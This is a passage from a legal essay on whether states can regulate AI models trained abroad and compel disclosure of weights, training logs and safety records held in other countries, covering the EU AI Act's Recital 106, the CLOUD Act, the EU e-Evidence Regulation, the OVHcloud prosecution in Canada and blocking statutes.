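The EU has also tried to deal with foreign training through legislation. Unless the owner has opted out, EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible material for text and data mining, which Szpunar thinks generally includes training. Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the Union to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including those opt-outs. The article does not specify where training must take place, but Recital 106, part of the preamble explaining the legislators' reasons, states that the duty applies wherever the copying happened.

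Suppose a French newspaper opts out, and an American developer copies its archive onto a server in Virginia. French copyright law does not cover that copy. According to the recital, the developer should have respected the opt-out anyway if it wants to offer the model in France.

The argument for the recital is fair competition. Without it, a company training in Paris would have to leave out the newspaper, while a rival could train on it in Virginia and sell a better model to the same French customers. Developers would have a reason to move training out of Europe, and European publishers would gain nothing from the rule. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the recital as an attempt to prevent this kind of shopping between legal systems. Supporters can also argue that the EU is only setting a condition for selling in its own market and leaves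 copying in Virginia to American law.

The most prominent critic, the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, sees a clash between copyright law, which is tied to the place of copying, and an act that applies to any model offered in the Union (*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, 2025). In a blog post of the same title, published by Wolters Kluwer, he argues that the recital goes further than the article it is supposed to explain. The Court of Justice has held many times that recitals have no binding force of their own. They can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but they cannot add a new duty.

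The dispute is over what it means to have a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright". If that law does not apply to copying in Virginia, the developer can argue that its policy need not cover copying there. But most of the largest developers are American or Chinese and do much of their training outside the Union, so on this reading the article would leave out much of the training it was written for. A court could reasonably use the recital to avoid that result.

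Quintais is probably right that the recital creates no copyright claim, so the French newspaper could not use it to win damages for the Virginia copy. The European Commission has a better case for fining a developer that has no policy on opt-outs, because the article itself requires one. Whether the policy must cover training abroad will remain uncertain until a court rules or legislators move the recital's wording into the article.

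### Where does a training run take place?

All these arguments depend on a model having a single place of training, but it may have several. The original Stable Diffusion came largely from researchers at a university in Munich. Stability, in London, paid for the computing, which ran on Amazon's machines in the eastern United States. The training pictures came from a list of web links compiled by LAION, a German non-profit, and were hosted on servers all over the world.

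Copyright lawyers can often avoid choosing one place, because they look at each act of copying separately. A German photographer sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to check it against its caption. In 2024, a Hamburg court applied German law and found that an exception for scientific research covered the download. The court did not need to consider where anyone had later trained a model on LAION's dataset. *All AIs on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions* (Scannell, 2025) examines the ruling alongside recital 106 of the Act.

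Stability's London headquarters was not enough to sustain Getty's training claim, because what matters is where each copy is made. If an engineer in London downloads a file onto a server in Virginia, the new copy is made in Virginia. British law also prohibits authorising someone else's copying, but only if the copying takes place in Britain.

Developers can also split the training itself. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a much smaller model, INTELLECT-1, on machines spread over three continents. Usually each site trains on a different share of the data and regularly exchanges updates with the others. A particular book might therefore be processed on a server in Finland but not on one in Texas, and only the developer's logs would show where it was used.

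A developer might avoid a safety regulator's size threshold by splitting a training run between countries. If Malaysia required outside tests for large runs, ByteDance could do half the work there and half in Indonesia, then argue that neither half was large enough to count. Malaysia could prevent this by measuring the whole run and applying its rule whenever a substantial part took place on its territory. That part would give Malaysia a territorial connection to the run, but it would need ByteDance's records to find out about the rest.

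A developer can also do the expensive early training in one country and fine-tune the model in another, using far less computing power to teach it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A rule that covered only the early training would miss changes that matter a great deal for safety.

### Safety rules need not stop at the border

A legislature that wants to regulate foreign-trained models for safety has more freedom than a judge in a copyright case, because it can also rely on the developer's nationality or on sales in its own market. In 2016 the Court of Justice considered the EU's ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals. Some companies had tested ingredients outside the EU so that they could sell in Japan and China. The Court held that the EU could keep the resulting products off its market if the companies relied on those tests to prove that the products were safe, regardless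 of where the tests took place.

The British rule on imported copies could be a template for a similar rule on AI. A statute could forbid anyone to supply a model in Britain if its training would have broken British safety rules had it taken place there. Nobody would have to decide whether the weights "contained" anything, the question on which Getty's claim failed. But Parliament would have to specify whether the ban also covered models that run on foreign servers and serve British users over the internet.

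A safety regulator has fewer courts to choose from than a copyright owner. Getty could sue in the United States, where the training took place, and has done so in California. A court may also apply another country's copyright law, as in the Stormtrooper case. But courts generally refuse to enforce another state's penal or regulatory law, so if Malaysia fined ByteDance for skipping a safety test, it could not expect an English court to enforce the fine.

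Getty spent more than two years on a claim that depended on where the model was trained, against a company based in the same city as the court, and never found the evidence it needed. A regulator whose powers depended on the place of training would have to prove the same kind of fact, often from logs that the developer keeps on a server in another country.

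## Can a state obtain weights and safety records stored abroad?

A regulator that needs a training log stored in another country can ask that country's government to obtain it. This treaty process, called mutual legal assistance, is slow and open mainly to criminal investigators. The United States and the EU have therefore passed laws that let investigators order some companies to hand over data directly, wherever the servers are. Legislators wrote these laws with emails and phone records in mind. The laws also cover many of the files that an AI developer keeps on rented machines, but they give nobody a right to inspect a model.

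### Asking the other government

German prosecutors who suspect that a hacker kept his attack plans in an account with an American cloud company cannot get his files just by asking the company. The law firm ZwillGen explains that lawyers generally read American law as forbidding communications companies to give stored content directly to foreign governments. The companies may voluntarily hand over other data, such as billing details, but they usually want a formal request first.

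Germany therefore sends its request to the Office of International Affairs in the US Justice Department. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) describes what happens next. Staff first check that the request satisfies the treaty and American law. To get the contents of an account, Germany must show probable cause, meaning facts that make it probable the account contains evidence of a crime. Foreign prosecutors often fail to do this at first, so the American lawyers write back with questions. Once the facts are sufficient, an FBI agent swears to them and a judge issues a warrant. The company hands over the files, FBI contractors remove anything the warrant does not cover, and the rest goes to Germany.

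In 2013 the office had about 4,500 foreign requests pending, and Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to complain about the delays. A presidential review group put the average wait at ten months that year, according to R Street (2018), an American think tank. The FBI's share of the work used to take 12 to 18 months, and the Inspector General's auditors found that it averaged about four months between late 2016 and May 2020. But new requests rose by nearly 70 per cent between 2014 and 2020.

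Even if the records took only a few months to arrive, a developer could by then have finished a training run, released the model and replaced it. A safety regulator may not be able to use the treaties at all, because they generally cover only criminal matters.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

American investigators face the same wait when evidence is abroad, and in one drugs case they tried to avoid it. In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York, James Francis, issued a warrant ordering Microsoft to hand over the contents of an email account. Microsoft produced the account information it kept in the United States. It then found that the emails were on a server in Dublin, and asked the judge to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them.

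The government argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. Judge Francis agreed. According to Patterson Belknap's *The government cannot compel disclosure of emails stored on overseas servers*, he thought the seizure would take place where the government read the emails. Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his decision. When Microsoft still refused to comply, she held it in contempt, and the company appealed.

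Microsoft won in the Second Circuit in July 2016. In *Microsoft v. United States*, Judge Susan Carney used the presumption from *Morrison* that American statutes apply only within the United States. She found no sign that Congress had meant warrants under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, such as this one, to work abroad. She also concluded that the act was chiefly about the privacy of stored messages. Microsoft would have invaded the customer's privacy in Dublin, where it would have collected the emails, so the warrant would have applied the act outside the United States.

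Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but was uneasy about it. Microsoft chose a data centre based on the country a customer claimed to live in, and did not check the claim. According to JD Supra, a criminal could therefore avoid an American warrant by lying about where he lived. The government asked the full court to rehear the case, but in January 2017 the judges split four to four, which left the ruling in place.

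The ruling soon caused another problem, because Google automatically moved files between data centres and sometimes split one file between several countries. Investigators could not tell which government to ask. In February 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia declined to follow the Second Circuit and ordered Google to produce such files.

The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018 but never decided it. On 23 March Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which made the location of the data irrelevant. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and in April the Court ended the case because the parties no longer had a dispute to resolve. If the 2016 ruling had survived, an AI developer could have put its files out of reach of these warrants by storing them in a cloud region outside the United States.

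### What a company controls

The act's main disclosure rule, now section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*), requires a provider to preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States. The section does not create a new kind of warrant, so investigators still need a valid order under the 1986 act, but the provider can no longer object that the data is stored abroad.

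American courts have long applied a test of possession, custody or control. A company possesses a file on its own machines, has custody of one it keeps for somebody else, and controls one it has a legal right to obtain. Some American courts also treat the practical ability to obtain a file as control. In civil cases, if an American company has access to servers in the EU, the other side can generally demand the data on them, according to ALFA International's *Stuck in the Middle with You*.

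Two companies can meet the test for the same file. Aolani has the disks in Malaysia that hold the ByteDance model's weights, and ByteDance can download the weights at any time. A court with authority over either company could order it to produce the weights, although Aolani might have only an encrypted copy. ByteDance could not avoid such an order by giving the passwords only to staff in Singapore, as long as head office can tell those staff what to do.

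Control is harder to prove when another company in the same group holds the records. A parent can usually obtain its subsidiary's records, but a sales subsidiary in New York may be unable to make its parent in Beijing release a training log. American judges will look at whether the subsidiary receives such documents in its ordinary work. A developer that employs its researchers and foreign sales staff through separate companies therefore has a reasonable defence against an order addressed to the sales company.

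The court must also have authority over the company. The CLOUD Act did not change the ordinary rules on jurisdiction, so CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* is probably too sweeping when it warns that the act covers a European firm that sells to customers in the United States. A cloud company with hundreds of American customers is likely to be within a court's authority, but one with a single small American account may not be. Aolani could plausibly argue that an American court has no authority over it, but Amazon or Microsoft could not if it ran the same cluster.

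Canadian courts have gone at least as far without a statute like the CLOUD Act. In 2022 the Quebec Superior Court held that Montreal police could order Snap, the American company behind Snapchat, to produce user data accessible only in California. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* explains that Snap's services and its Toronto office gave it a sufficient connection to Canada. In 2025 an Ontario judge made a similar order against OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary, despite the company's objection that French law forbade it to comply.

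### Applying the CLOUD Act to AI records

Section 2713 binds only businesses that provide a service for sending and receiving messages, and businesses that provide "computer storage or processing services" to the public. A company that rents AI chips to any customer who can pay fits the second description well.

The words "to the public" could exclude a data centre that serves a single customer under a specially negotiated contract. In 1998 a federal court in Chicago held that a firm that let its consultants use its internal email system was not serving the public. The operator of a private cluster might rely on the same reasoning. If it succeeded, investigators would have to use a subpoena or an ordinary search warrant, and an ordinary warrant would not normally reach a server abroad.

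The weights also appear to be covered. Section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out the legal process for obtaining each type of data, including material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent to the provider. That fairly describes training, in which a developer uploads text to rented machines and gets weights back. But the drafters had payroll and accounts in mind in 1986, and no court appears to have ruled on weights.

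A developer that runs a chatbot may count as a provider under section 2713 for its customers' conversations, because it processes the text they send. But the section does not cover the developer's own test results and incident reports, because those do not belong to any customer. American investigators can subpoena them directly from the developer. Courts accepted long before the CLOUD Act that a subpoena can require a company to bring its own business records from abroad. If OpenAI kept test results on Nscale's machines at Narvik, an American grand jury could demand them from OpenAI in San Francisco.

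| What American investigators want | Who holds it | Usual legal process | Must they suspect a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rented the machines, for how long, and how they paid | Cloud company | Subpoena | Not always |
| Detailed records of how the customer used the machines | Cloud company | Court order based on specific facts | Yes |
| Weights and other files on the rented machines | Cloud company | Search warrant | Yes |
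| Test results, incident reports and the developer's own copy of the weights | Developer | Subpoena | Not always |

The statute sometimes allows a subpoena or court order for files on rented machines too, but prosecutors have normally obtained a warrant since 2010, when a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires one for stored emails.

Investigators must suspect a crime to get a warrant here, just as they must to search the data centre, and this requirement hampers a safety regulator. They might get a warrant if they had evidence that the developer had lied to investors about its tests. The main exception is foreign intelligence, for which American agencies have separate powers. But those agencies work in secret, and a safety regulator could not easily use their findings in a public case.

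Subpoenas are more useful for supervision, because some regulators can issue them without suspecting a crime. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand documents from a company it suspects of deceiving customers, and the documents need only be relevant to a lawful inquiry. A developer may object that handing over the weights would expose its most valuable trade secret, and a judge might respond by limiting who can see them. The developer cannot refuse on the ground that the records would incriminate it, because American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination.

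#### When the files are encrypted

Encryption can defeat a warrant served on a cloud company as easily as it can defeat a police raid. The CLOUD Act does not require the company to decrypt its customers' data or to build systems that can. CMS considers it unlikely that a company without lawful access to the key would have to hand over the data at all. If the developer uses the cloud company's own key service, the company may be able to produce a readable copy. But if the developer manages its own keys, investigators have to go to the developer, so they cannot obtain the files without its knowledge.

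In the meantime, the government can at least use a section 2703 request to make the cloud company preserve existing records for 90 days, and it can renew the request once. No judge has to approve it. An encrypted copy of the weights is of little use without the key, but it could become important evidence if a court later forced the developer to hand the key over.

Cloud companies report that American investigators rarely obtain business customers' files from abroad. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 law enforcement requests worldwide for the data of business cloud customers. It gave American authorities content stored outside the United States for five foreign customers, none in the EU. Amazon says it has not given the US government any content stored abroad by its cloud division's business or government customers since it began counting in 2020. These are the companies'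 own figures, which CMS cite to reassure European customers. An investigation of a dangerous AI model would be an unusual case, so the figures may be a poor guide to what would happen in one.

### European production orders

The EU has a similar system, which its investigators can use against companies from anywhere in the world. The e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It lets a judge in one member state send a European Production Order to a company's office or legal representative in another without first asking that country's government, wherever the data is stored. Investigators previously had to wait up to 120 days for an answer from another member state, according to the European Commission's *E-evidence*.

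The Regulation covers messaging and telecommunications companies, internet domain services, and online services that store or process data for their users. The last group is covered only if storage is a "defining component" of the service, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, which reproduces much of the text. An ordinary cloud account qualifies. A company that rents out only processing time might argue that storage is incidental to its service, although training requires storage for the data and the saved copies of the model.

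A company must also offer its service in the Union and have a substantial connection to it, such as an office or a significant number of users. If Aolani rents machines only to customers in Asia, the Regulation does not cover it. ByteDance is covered because Europeans use TikTok, but a prosecutor could demand only data relating to that kind of service, which would exclude the test results of a separate AI model.

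Weights on a rented cloud server would probably count as "content data", which includes any digital data other than subscriber or traffic data. To get content data, investigators need a judge's approval and an offence that either carries a maximum sentence of at least three years or appears on a list that includes attacks on computer systems. They must normally approach the company that controls the data before the one that stores them, unless they cannot identify the controller or alerting it might damage the investigation. However, "controller" is a term from personal data law, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to a file of weights.

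#### Ten days, or eight hours

The company receives a certificate that specifies which data to produce, and it must preserve them immediately. It normally has ten days to hand them over. In an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, directly or through an attack on critical infrastructure, it has eight hours. If investigators are not yet ready to request the data, they can order the company to preserve them for 60 days and can extend the order by another 30.

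If the order is for content, the judge must usually also notify the member state where the company has its representative. That state can object within the ten days, for instance because the order would plainly violate a fundamental right. If the company ignores a valid order, the same state enforces it and must be able to fine the company up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Many governments were late in preparing for this. In March 2026 the Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported full implementation of the accompanying directive, which requires companies to appoint representatives (ComplexDiscovery, *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August*, 2026). *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (Houthoff, 2026) still found significant gaps in the Netherlands and elsewhere on the day the Regulation took effect. *The EU's E-Evidence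 Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) points out that, as a result, a judge may not know whom to send the order to.

#### If foreign law forbids disclosure

The German prosecutors from the earlier example could now send an order for the hacker's files to the cloud company's representative in Dublin. The company might reply that American law forbids it to disclose the files' content. Article 17 of the Regulation gives it ten days to make that objection and explain the American law. It cannot object merely because the files are in the United States, or because American law sets different conditions for such orders.

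The German authority can then withdraw the order or ask a German court to review it. The company does not have to produce the files while the court decides. The judge first checks whether the American law applies and prohibits disclosure. If it does, the judge weighs the interests that law protects against Germany's interest in the evidence. Relevant factors include the seriousness of the crime, how closely the case and the company are connected to each country, and the penalties the company might face in the United States.

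Under this procedure, a company can do more than choose which country's penalty to face, but a court in the country seeking the evidence makes the decision. If the German judge upholds the order, it remains binding in Germany even if compliance is illegal in America.

#### No help for the AI regulator

European Production Orders are available only in criminal cases, so the European Commission, which supervises frontier models under the AI Act, could not use one to check whether a developer had assessed its model properly. The Commission would need its own power to demand documents.

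EU regulators have such powers in other fields and have used them to seek records held outside the Union. The Commission suspected that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received unfair subsidies, and asked the company's European subsidiaries for staff mailboxes held in China. Nuctech challenged the request in court and wanted it suspended in the meantime, partly because it feared punishment under Chinese law. The EU's General Court refused to suspend it, according to JD Supra's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*. That was an interim ruling under a different statute, but it suggests that a developer with European subsidiaries could not count on delaying a regulator just by keeping its records in China.

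### Disclosure is not an audit

All these orders concern information that already exists. The e-Evidence Regulation explicitly covers only data that the company has stored when the order arrives. If a developer never tested whether its model could help make a pathogen, it has no result to produce, and neither the Regulation nor the CLOUD Act can make it run the test. A judge also could not use either law to order stronger safety filters or take the model offline. A preservation order makes the company keep a copy of the weights but does not stop it from serving the model to customers.

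Investigators who obtain a copy of the weights and can decrypt it could run the model and test it themselves. But a warrant would limit them to looking for evidence of the suspected crime. What they test might also differ from the public service, which adds filters and software tools that are not part of the weights.

A state has a better chance through American civil litigation. The federal rules of procedure allow a party to a lawsuit to ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic material that the other side controls. In the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers and experts searched training data on computers that OpenAI provided. A regulator that sued a developer might ask for similar access to a model, but it would need grounds to sue, and the judge would decide how much access to allow.

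A defender of production orders could reply that records are most of what an auditor needs. Large developers test their models extensively before release. Their files may contain full transcripts of those tests, reports of earlier incidents, and messages in which engineers warned their managers. An outside tester with a customer account would see none of this. After an accident, the records may be more useful than a new test, because the developer may have changed the model since then.

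The reply is strong when investigating something that has already gone wrong. It is weaker when a regulator has to decide whether a model is safe to release, because the developer chose which tests to run and how much effort to put into them. Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed their official emissions tests, but when researchers at West Virginia University drove two of them on ordinary roads in 2013, the cars emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that its software recognised the official test and reduced emissions while it lasted, so a regulator that read only the certification results would have found nothing wrong.

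Production orders can also make the records worse. A cautious manager who knows that any alarming result might reach a prosecutor may decide not to run the test, or may ask the company's lawyers to commission it and then claim that the results are confidential legal advice. Not all developers would do this, since they need good tests to build good models, but the temptation is greatest in tests for the dangerous abilities that a regulator most wants to know about.

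A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring certain tests and making developers keep the raw results for several years. The regulator could then use a production order to obtain those results, and the legislature could make it an offence not to keep them. This would be much cheaper than employing a team of government testers. But the regulator would have results only from the tests that the rule's drafters thought to require, and it would still need access to the model to run a new one.

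## What happens when one state orders disclosure and another forbids it?

A company with records in several countries may have to break one country's law to obey another's, because one government orders it to hand over the records and another makes doing so an offence. Judges have dealt with this problem for decades in disputes over banks, aircraft and diesel engines, and they usually order disclosure. In the most instructive recent case, police wanted records linked to four internet addresses. The same kind of records would show who had rented a training cluster.

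### OVHcloud's two sets of orders

On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to identify the customers behind four IP addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The Canadian lawyer David Fraser writes in *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025) that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) needed the data for a national security investigation. The RCMP asked for account details and metadata, but not message content. The order named both the French parent company and its subsidiary in Montreal.

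A French law forbids companies to give such information directly to foreign authorities. The agency that oversees this law, SISSE, confirmed in letters of May 2024 and January 2025 that direct disclosure to the RCMP would be illegal, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*, which draws on court documents. France did not object to the investigation itself. Its Ministry of Justice offered to speed up a request under the mutual legal assistance treaty, and OVHcloud had already preserved the data. The RCMP and the prosecutors still insisted on direct disclosure.

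On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order and gave OVHcloud until 27 October to comply. She used the idea of "virtual presence", from a case about classified advertisements, to explain how an Ontario court had authority over a French company with no premises in Canada.

#### Brecknell and virtual presence

In *British Columbia (Attorney General) v. Brecknell* (2018), police wanted records about a posting on Craigslist, a Californian website. Craigslist had no office in British Columbia, but it connected local buyers and sellers and earned money from them. The province's Court of Appeal concluded that this made Craigslist a person in Canada, and called a distinction between physical and virtual presence "formalistic and artificial".

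*Une ordonnance de communication n'a aucun effet extraterritorial* (Revue de droit criminel, 2018) reproduces the court's reasoning. The Canadian Criminal Code lets a judge order a person to produce documents they possess or control. The judges saw little sense in asking where a company exercises control, because the manager who authorises a search of the files, the employee who retrieves them and the server that stores them may all be in different places. They accepted that Canadian police could not search Craigslist's offices in California, but in their view a production order took effect in Canada because it was directed at a person present there.

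The court also held that a judge may make an order that would be hard to enforce, although the difficulty is a reason to hesitate. Canada can therefore claim authority over a foreign website under *Brecknell* even if it has no way to enforce its orders.

Another Canadian court soon considered the same question and concluded that production orders have no effect abroad (Revue de droit criminel, 2018). *Brecknell* has nevertheless received more support. Alberta's Court of Appeal followed it in *R v Love* (2022), and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in April 2023 (Mostowfi, 2023).

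Judge Perkins-McVey found that OVHcloud had a virtual presence because it ran data centres in Canada and its website presented the group as one global business. She also found that the Canadian subsidiary had enough control over the data to be bound by the order. The subsidiary had previously helped police identify a customer behind an address in Germany, and it could have data preserved.

She accepted that the French law applied to the data. But she saw no real risk of prosecution, because France rarely enforced the law, and she thought Canada's national security interest outweighed comity. Using the treaty was optional and could be slow, so the police were free to choose the production order instead.

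#### Fraser's objections

Fraser (2020) had already criticised the *Brecknell* decision in an academic journal article, *British Columbia (Attorney General) v. Brecknell*. He argued that a company with only a virtual presence is not present in Canada for the purposes of the Criminal Code. He also objected that the court had not heard from both sides in the usual way, because Craigslist never took part and a lawyer appointed by the Court of Appeal had to argue against the order.

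Fraser thinks the OVHcloud ruling makes matters worse. Craigslist had promised to comply if police obtained an order, and no foreign law prevented it from doing so, whereas OVHcloud rejected the court's authority and faced prosecution at home if it complied. Fraser also points out that Canadian law, like American law, has a presumption against applying statutes abroad. The only mention of territory in the rules on production orders is that the orders have effect "throughout Canada".

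Fraser's criticism of the finding on control is especially convincing, since a subsidiary cannot give orders to its parent. He compares OVHcloud's earlier help to borrowing a tool from his parents for a friend, which would not mean he controlled the tool. If courts treat past help as proof of control, a careful subsidiary will stop helping the police.

*Brecknell* has a reasonable answer to some of this, which is that a company that earns money from customers in a country should not be able to avoid its courts just by hiring nobody there. But every other country where the company has customers can make the same argument. If Canada can order a French company to disregard French law, Fraser doubts that Canada could object on principle when a Chinese court orders a Canadian company to disregard Canadian law.

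The ruling is weakest in its treatment of the treaty. A slow treaty process is a good reason to order disclosure when evidence is needed urgently or might disappear, but OVHcloud had preserved the data and France had offered to process a request within weeks.

#### Criminal charges

On 31 July 2026, 27 months after the original order, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply with a production order and obstructing justice. The company intends to contest the charges. In October 2025 it had asked Ontario's Superior Court to review Judge Perkins-McVey's decision, but no ruling appears to have been published.

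The Criminal Code punishes only those who disobey a production order without a lawful excuse. OVHcloud may therefore argue at trial that French law gave it such an excuse, and another judge would have to consider the conflict. Canada can put pressure on OVHcloud because the company has two data centres there. The same charges would put much less pressure on a company with no staff or property in Canada.

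Canadian legislators have also considered a gentler method. Bill C-22, which Michael Geist examined in March in *Scoping in the Tech Giants* (2026), would let a judge authorise police to request account information from a foreign company. The company could refuse. Geist, a law professor, explains the need for the bill by saying that Canadian production orders have no force abroad. That is hard to reconcile with the order against OVHcloud. If such an order already binds any foreign company with a virtual presence in Canada, police have much less need for permission to make voluntary requests.

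### Laws that forbid disclosure

Lawyers usually call the French law a blocking statute, meaning a law that forbids people to give information to foreign authorities, or to obey certain foreign measures, outside approved channels. France passed it in 1968 to protect shipping records and greatly extended it in 1980, partly to resist demands for documents in American lawsuits. Cockerill (2024) sets out the law's terms in *Thomas John Joshua & Ors v Renault SA & Ors*, an English High Court judgment on diesel emissions.

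Article 1 forbids French nationals, residents and companies to give foreign public authorities information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Article 1 bis is broader and forbids anyone to request or disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, unless they use a treaty or another lawful channel. A training log is technical information, so a French operator that sent one directly to a foreign court would probably break Article 1 bis.

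An individual who breaks the law faces up to six months in prison or a fine of €18,000, and a company faces a fine of up to €90,000 for each breach. A 2022 decree made SISSE the single contact for companies that receive foreign demands. SISSE must issue an opinion within a month on whether the law applies. The opinion is binding under Article 1 but not under Article 1 bis.

Rouhette, Barda and Aramouni, lawyers at a firm that represented Renault, dislike the name "blocking statute", arguing that the law only directs people to treaties that their own governments have signed. That description fits the OVHcloud case well, since France was trying to provide the data. Their argument is less reassuring to a safety regulator, because most treaties on criminal evidence do not cover routine supervision and the main treaty on civil evidence covers only civil and commercial matters.

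#### Personal and non-personal data

The EU has a narrower rule for personal data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to disclose such data is enforceable in the Union only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad remain available. A company might rely on the one for transfers necessary for legal claims, but it would have to show that it needed to send that particular data. An unlawful transfer can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than the French law allows.

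Customer conversations with a chatbot often contain personal data, but training logs, hardware records and test results mostly do not. Model weights usually do not either, although they may if the model has memorised facts about identifiable people. The GDPR therefore gives a cloud company little help in refusing to disclose many of the records a safety investigator would want most.

Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU Data Act has required cloud companies to take legal, technical and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the Union, if that access would conflict with EU or national law. Access to model weights could easily create such a conflict, because weights are valuable trade secrets.

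Suppose an American developer rents machines in Finland from a cloud company, and a court outside the EU orders the cloud company to produce the weights. Under Article 32, the order is enforceable in the Union only if it rests on an international agreement. Without such an agreement, the company may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and give reasons, allows a court to review the company's objections, and lets that court take account of the interests that EU law protects. The company can ask a national authority for an opinion on whether the order meets these conditions. If the authority finds that it does not, or does not answer within a month, the company may refuse.

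A carefully drafted search warrant could satisfy these conditions, so Article 32 does not completely block access to the weights. The article also binds the cloud company but not its customer. If the foreign court sends the order to the developer instead, Article 32 gives the developer no reason to refuse, even though the files are on the same machines in Finland.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would broadly keep these rules for cloud companies and extend them to some organisations that handle shared public data. The rules would still not cover orders addressed to developers.

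#### China's approval rule

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If the consequences are serious, a company that does so can be fined up to five million yuan and lose its business licence.

This would cover the logs that ByteDance keeps in Beijing, but its wording would not cover the copy of the model on Aolani's machines in Malaysia. A foreign investigator therefore has good reason to ask for the Malaysian copy first, and ByteDance has equally good reason to keep its most sensitive records in China.

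### How judges choose

In 1980 a light aircraft built by two French state-owned companies crashed in Iowa. The injured people sued in the United States and asked for the companies' documents. The companies replied that the French blocking statute required their opponents to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad for civil and commercial cases. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that a foreign blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order disclosure.

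American judges have since weighed five factors drawn from that judgment. They consider how important the documents are to the case, how specific the request is, and whether the information originated in the United States. They also ask whether the other side could get the information another way, and whether refusing or ordering disclosure would harm important interests of either country. Many courts also consider the hardship the company would suffer and whether it has acted in good faith.

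OVHcloud would have had a respectable argument under this test, because France was offering another way to get the data. An AI developer that keeps its records in China might have a weaker one, because a request for a few named safety tests would be specific and important, and a treaty request to Beijing might well produce nothing.

American courts sometimes enforce disclosure orders even when complying could lead to prosecution abroad. In *Richmark* (1992), a Chinese company that had lost a lawsuit refused to reveal its assets to the winner. Chinese officials had ordered it not to disclose them, but a federal appeals court upheld contempt fines of $10,000 a day. The judges accepted that the company might be prosecuted in China, but gave more weight to enforcing an American judgment.

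#### A real risk of prosecution

English judges use a similar balancing test and pay particular attention to whether the company faces a real risk of prosecution. Renault, Peugeot and Citroën relied on that risk in 2024 while defending diesel emissions claims by more than 145,000 people. They wanted to provide documents only through a commissioner appointed under the Hague Convention, which everyone agreed would remove any risk of prosecution in France.

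The companies argued that the 2022 decree had fundamentally changed the situation. SISSE had received 38 referrals in its first year as the single contact, and French authorities had sent summonses to one employee of Renault and one of the Peugeot-Citroën group. The claimants pointed to the scarcity of convictions, as the experts on both sides knew of only one in more than forty years. In that case, a French lawyer who had fraudulently obtained information from a former director was fined €10,000. The judge, Mrs Justice Cockerill, thought it most unlikely that any other convictions had gone unreported.

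Batchelor, Junck and colleagues report in *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* that the English judge found no real risk of prosecution and refused to send the parties through the Hague process. She would not lightly make a company break its own country's criminal law, but she assumed that French authorities would respect an English court's order as a matter of comity.

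Rouhette and colleagues reply that comity should have led the English court to respect the French law. They also argue that the court considered only the danger to the carmakers, although the French law forbids requesting documents too, so on their reading the claimants were also breaking it. They add that French criminal investigations are secret, so the lack of public convictions may be misleading. Mrs Justice Cockerill's answer on convictions seems right, but she conceded that nobody could know how many investigations had not yet led to charges.

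The English test tends to reinforce itself. French prosecutors have little reason to punish a company that handed over documents only because a foreign judge ordered it to. The lack of prosecutions then becomes evidence in the next case that companies face no real risk of prosecution. To break this pattern, France would have to prosecute one of its own companies for giving in to pressure the law was meant to protect it from.

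#### Proving that foreign law applies

Nuctech, the Chinese scanner maker, failed at an earlier stage in resisting the European Commission's demand for staff mailboxes. In August 2024 the president of the EU's General Court found that its European subsidiaries had not proved that Chinese law prohibited access. They had also not shown that they could not reach the mailboxes, nor had they suggested another lawful way to provide the information. The vice-president of the Court of Justice dismissed their appeal in March 2025.

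The president also reasoned that the Commission could ask for records abroad because it was investigating conduct with substantial effects in the Union. Otherwise, companies could avoid EU law by storing their data elsewhere. Batchelor and colleagues point out that he did not need this argument, since the request for suspension failed on other grounds. The order did not decide what happens when a local subsidiary truly cannot reach its parent's files.

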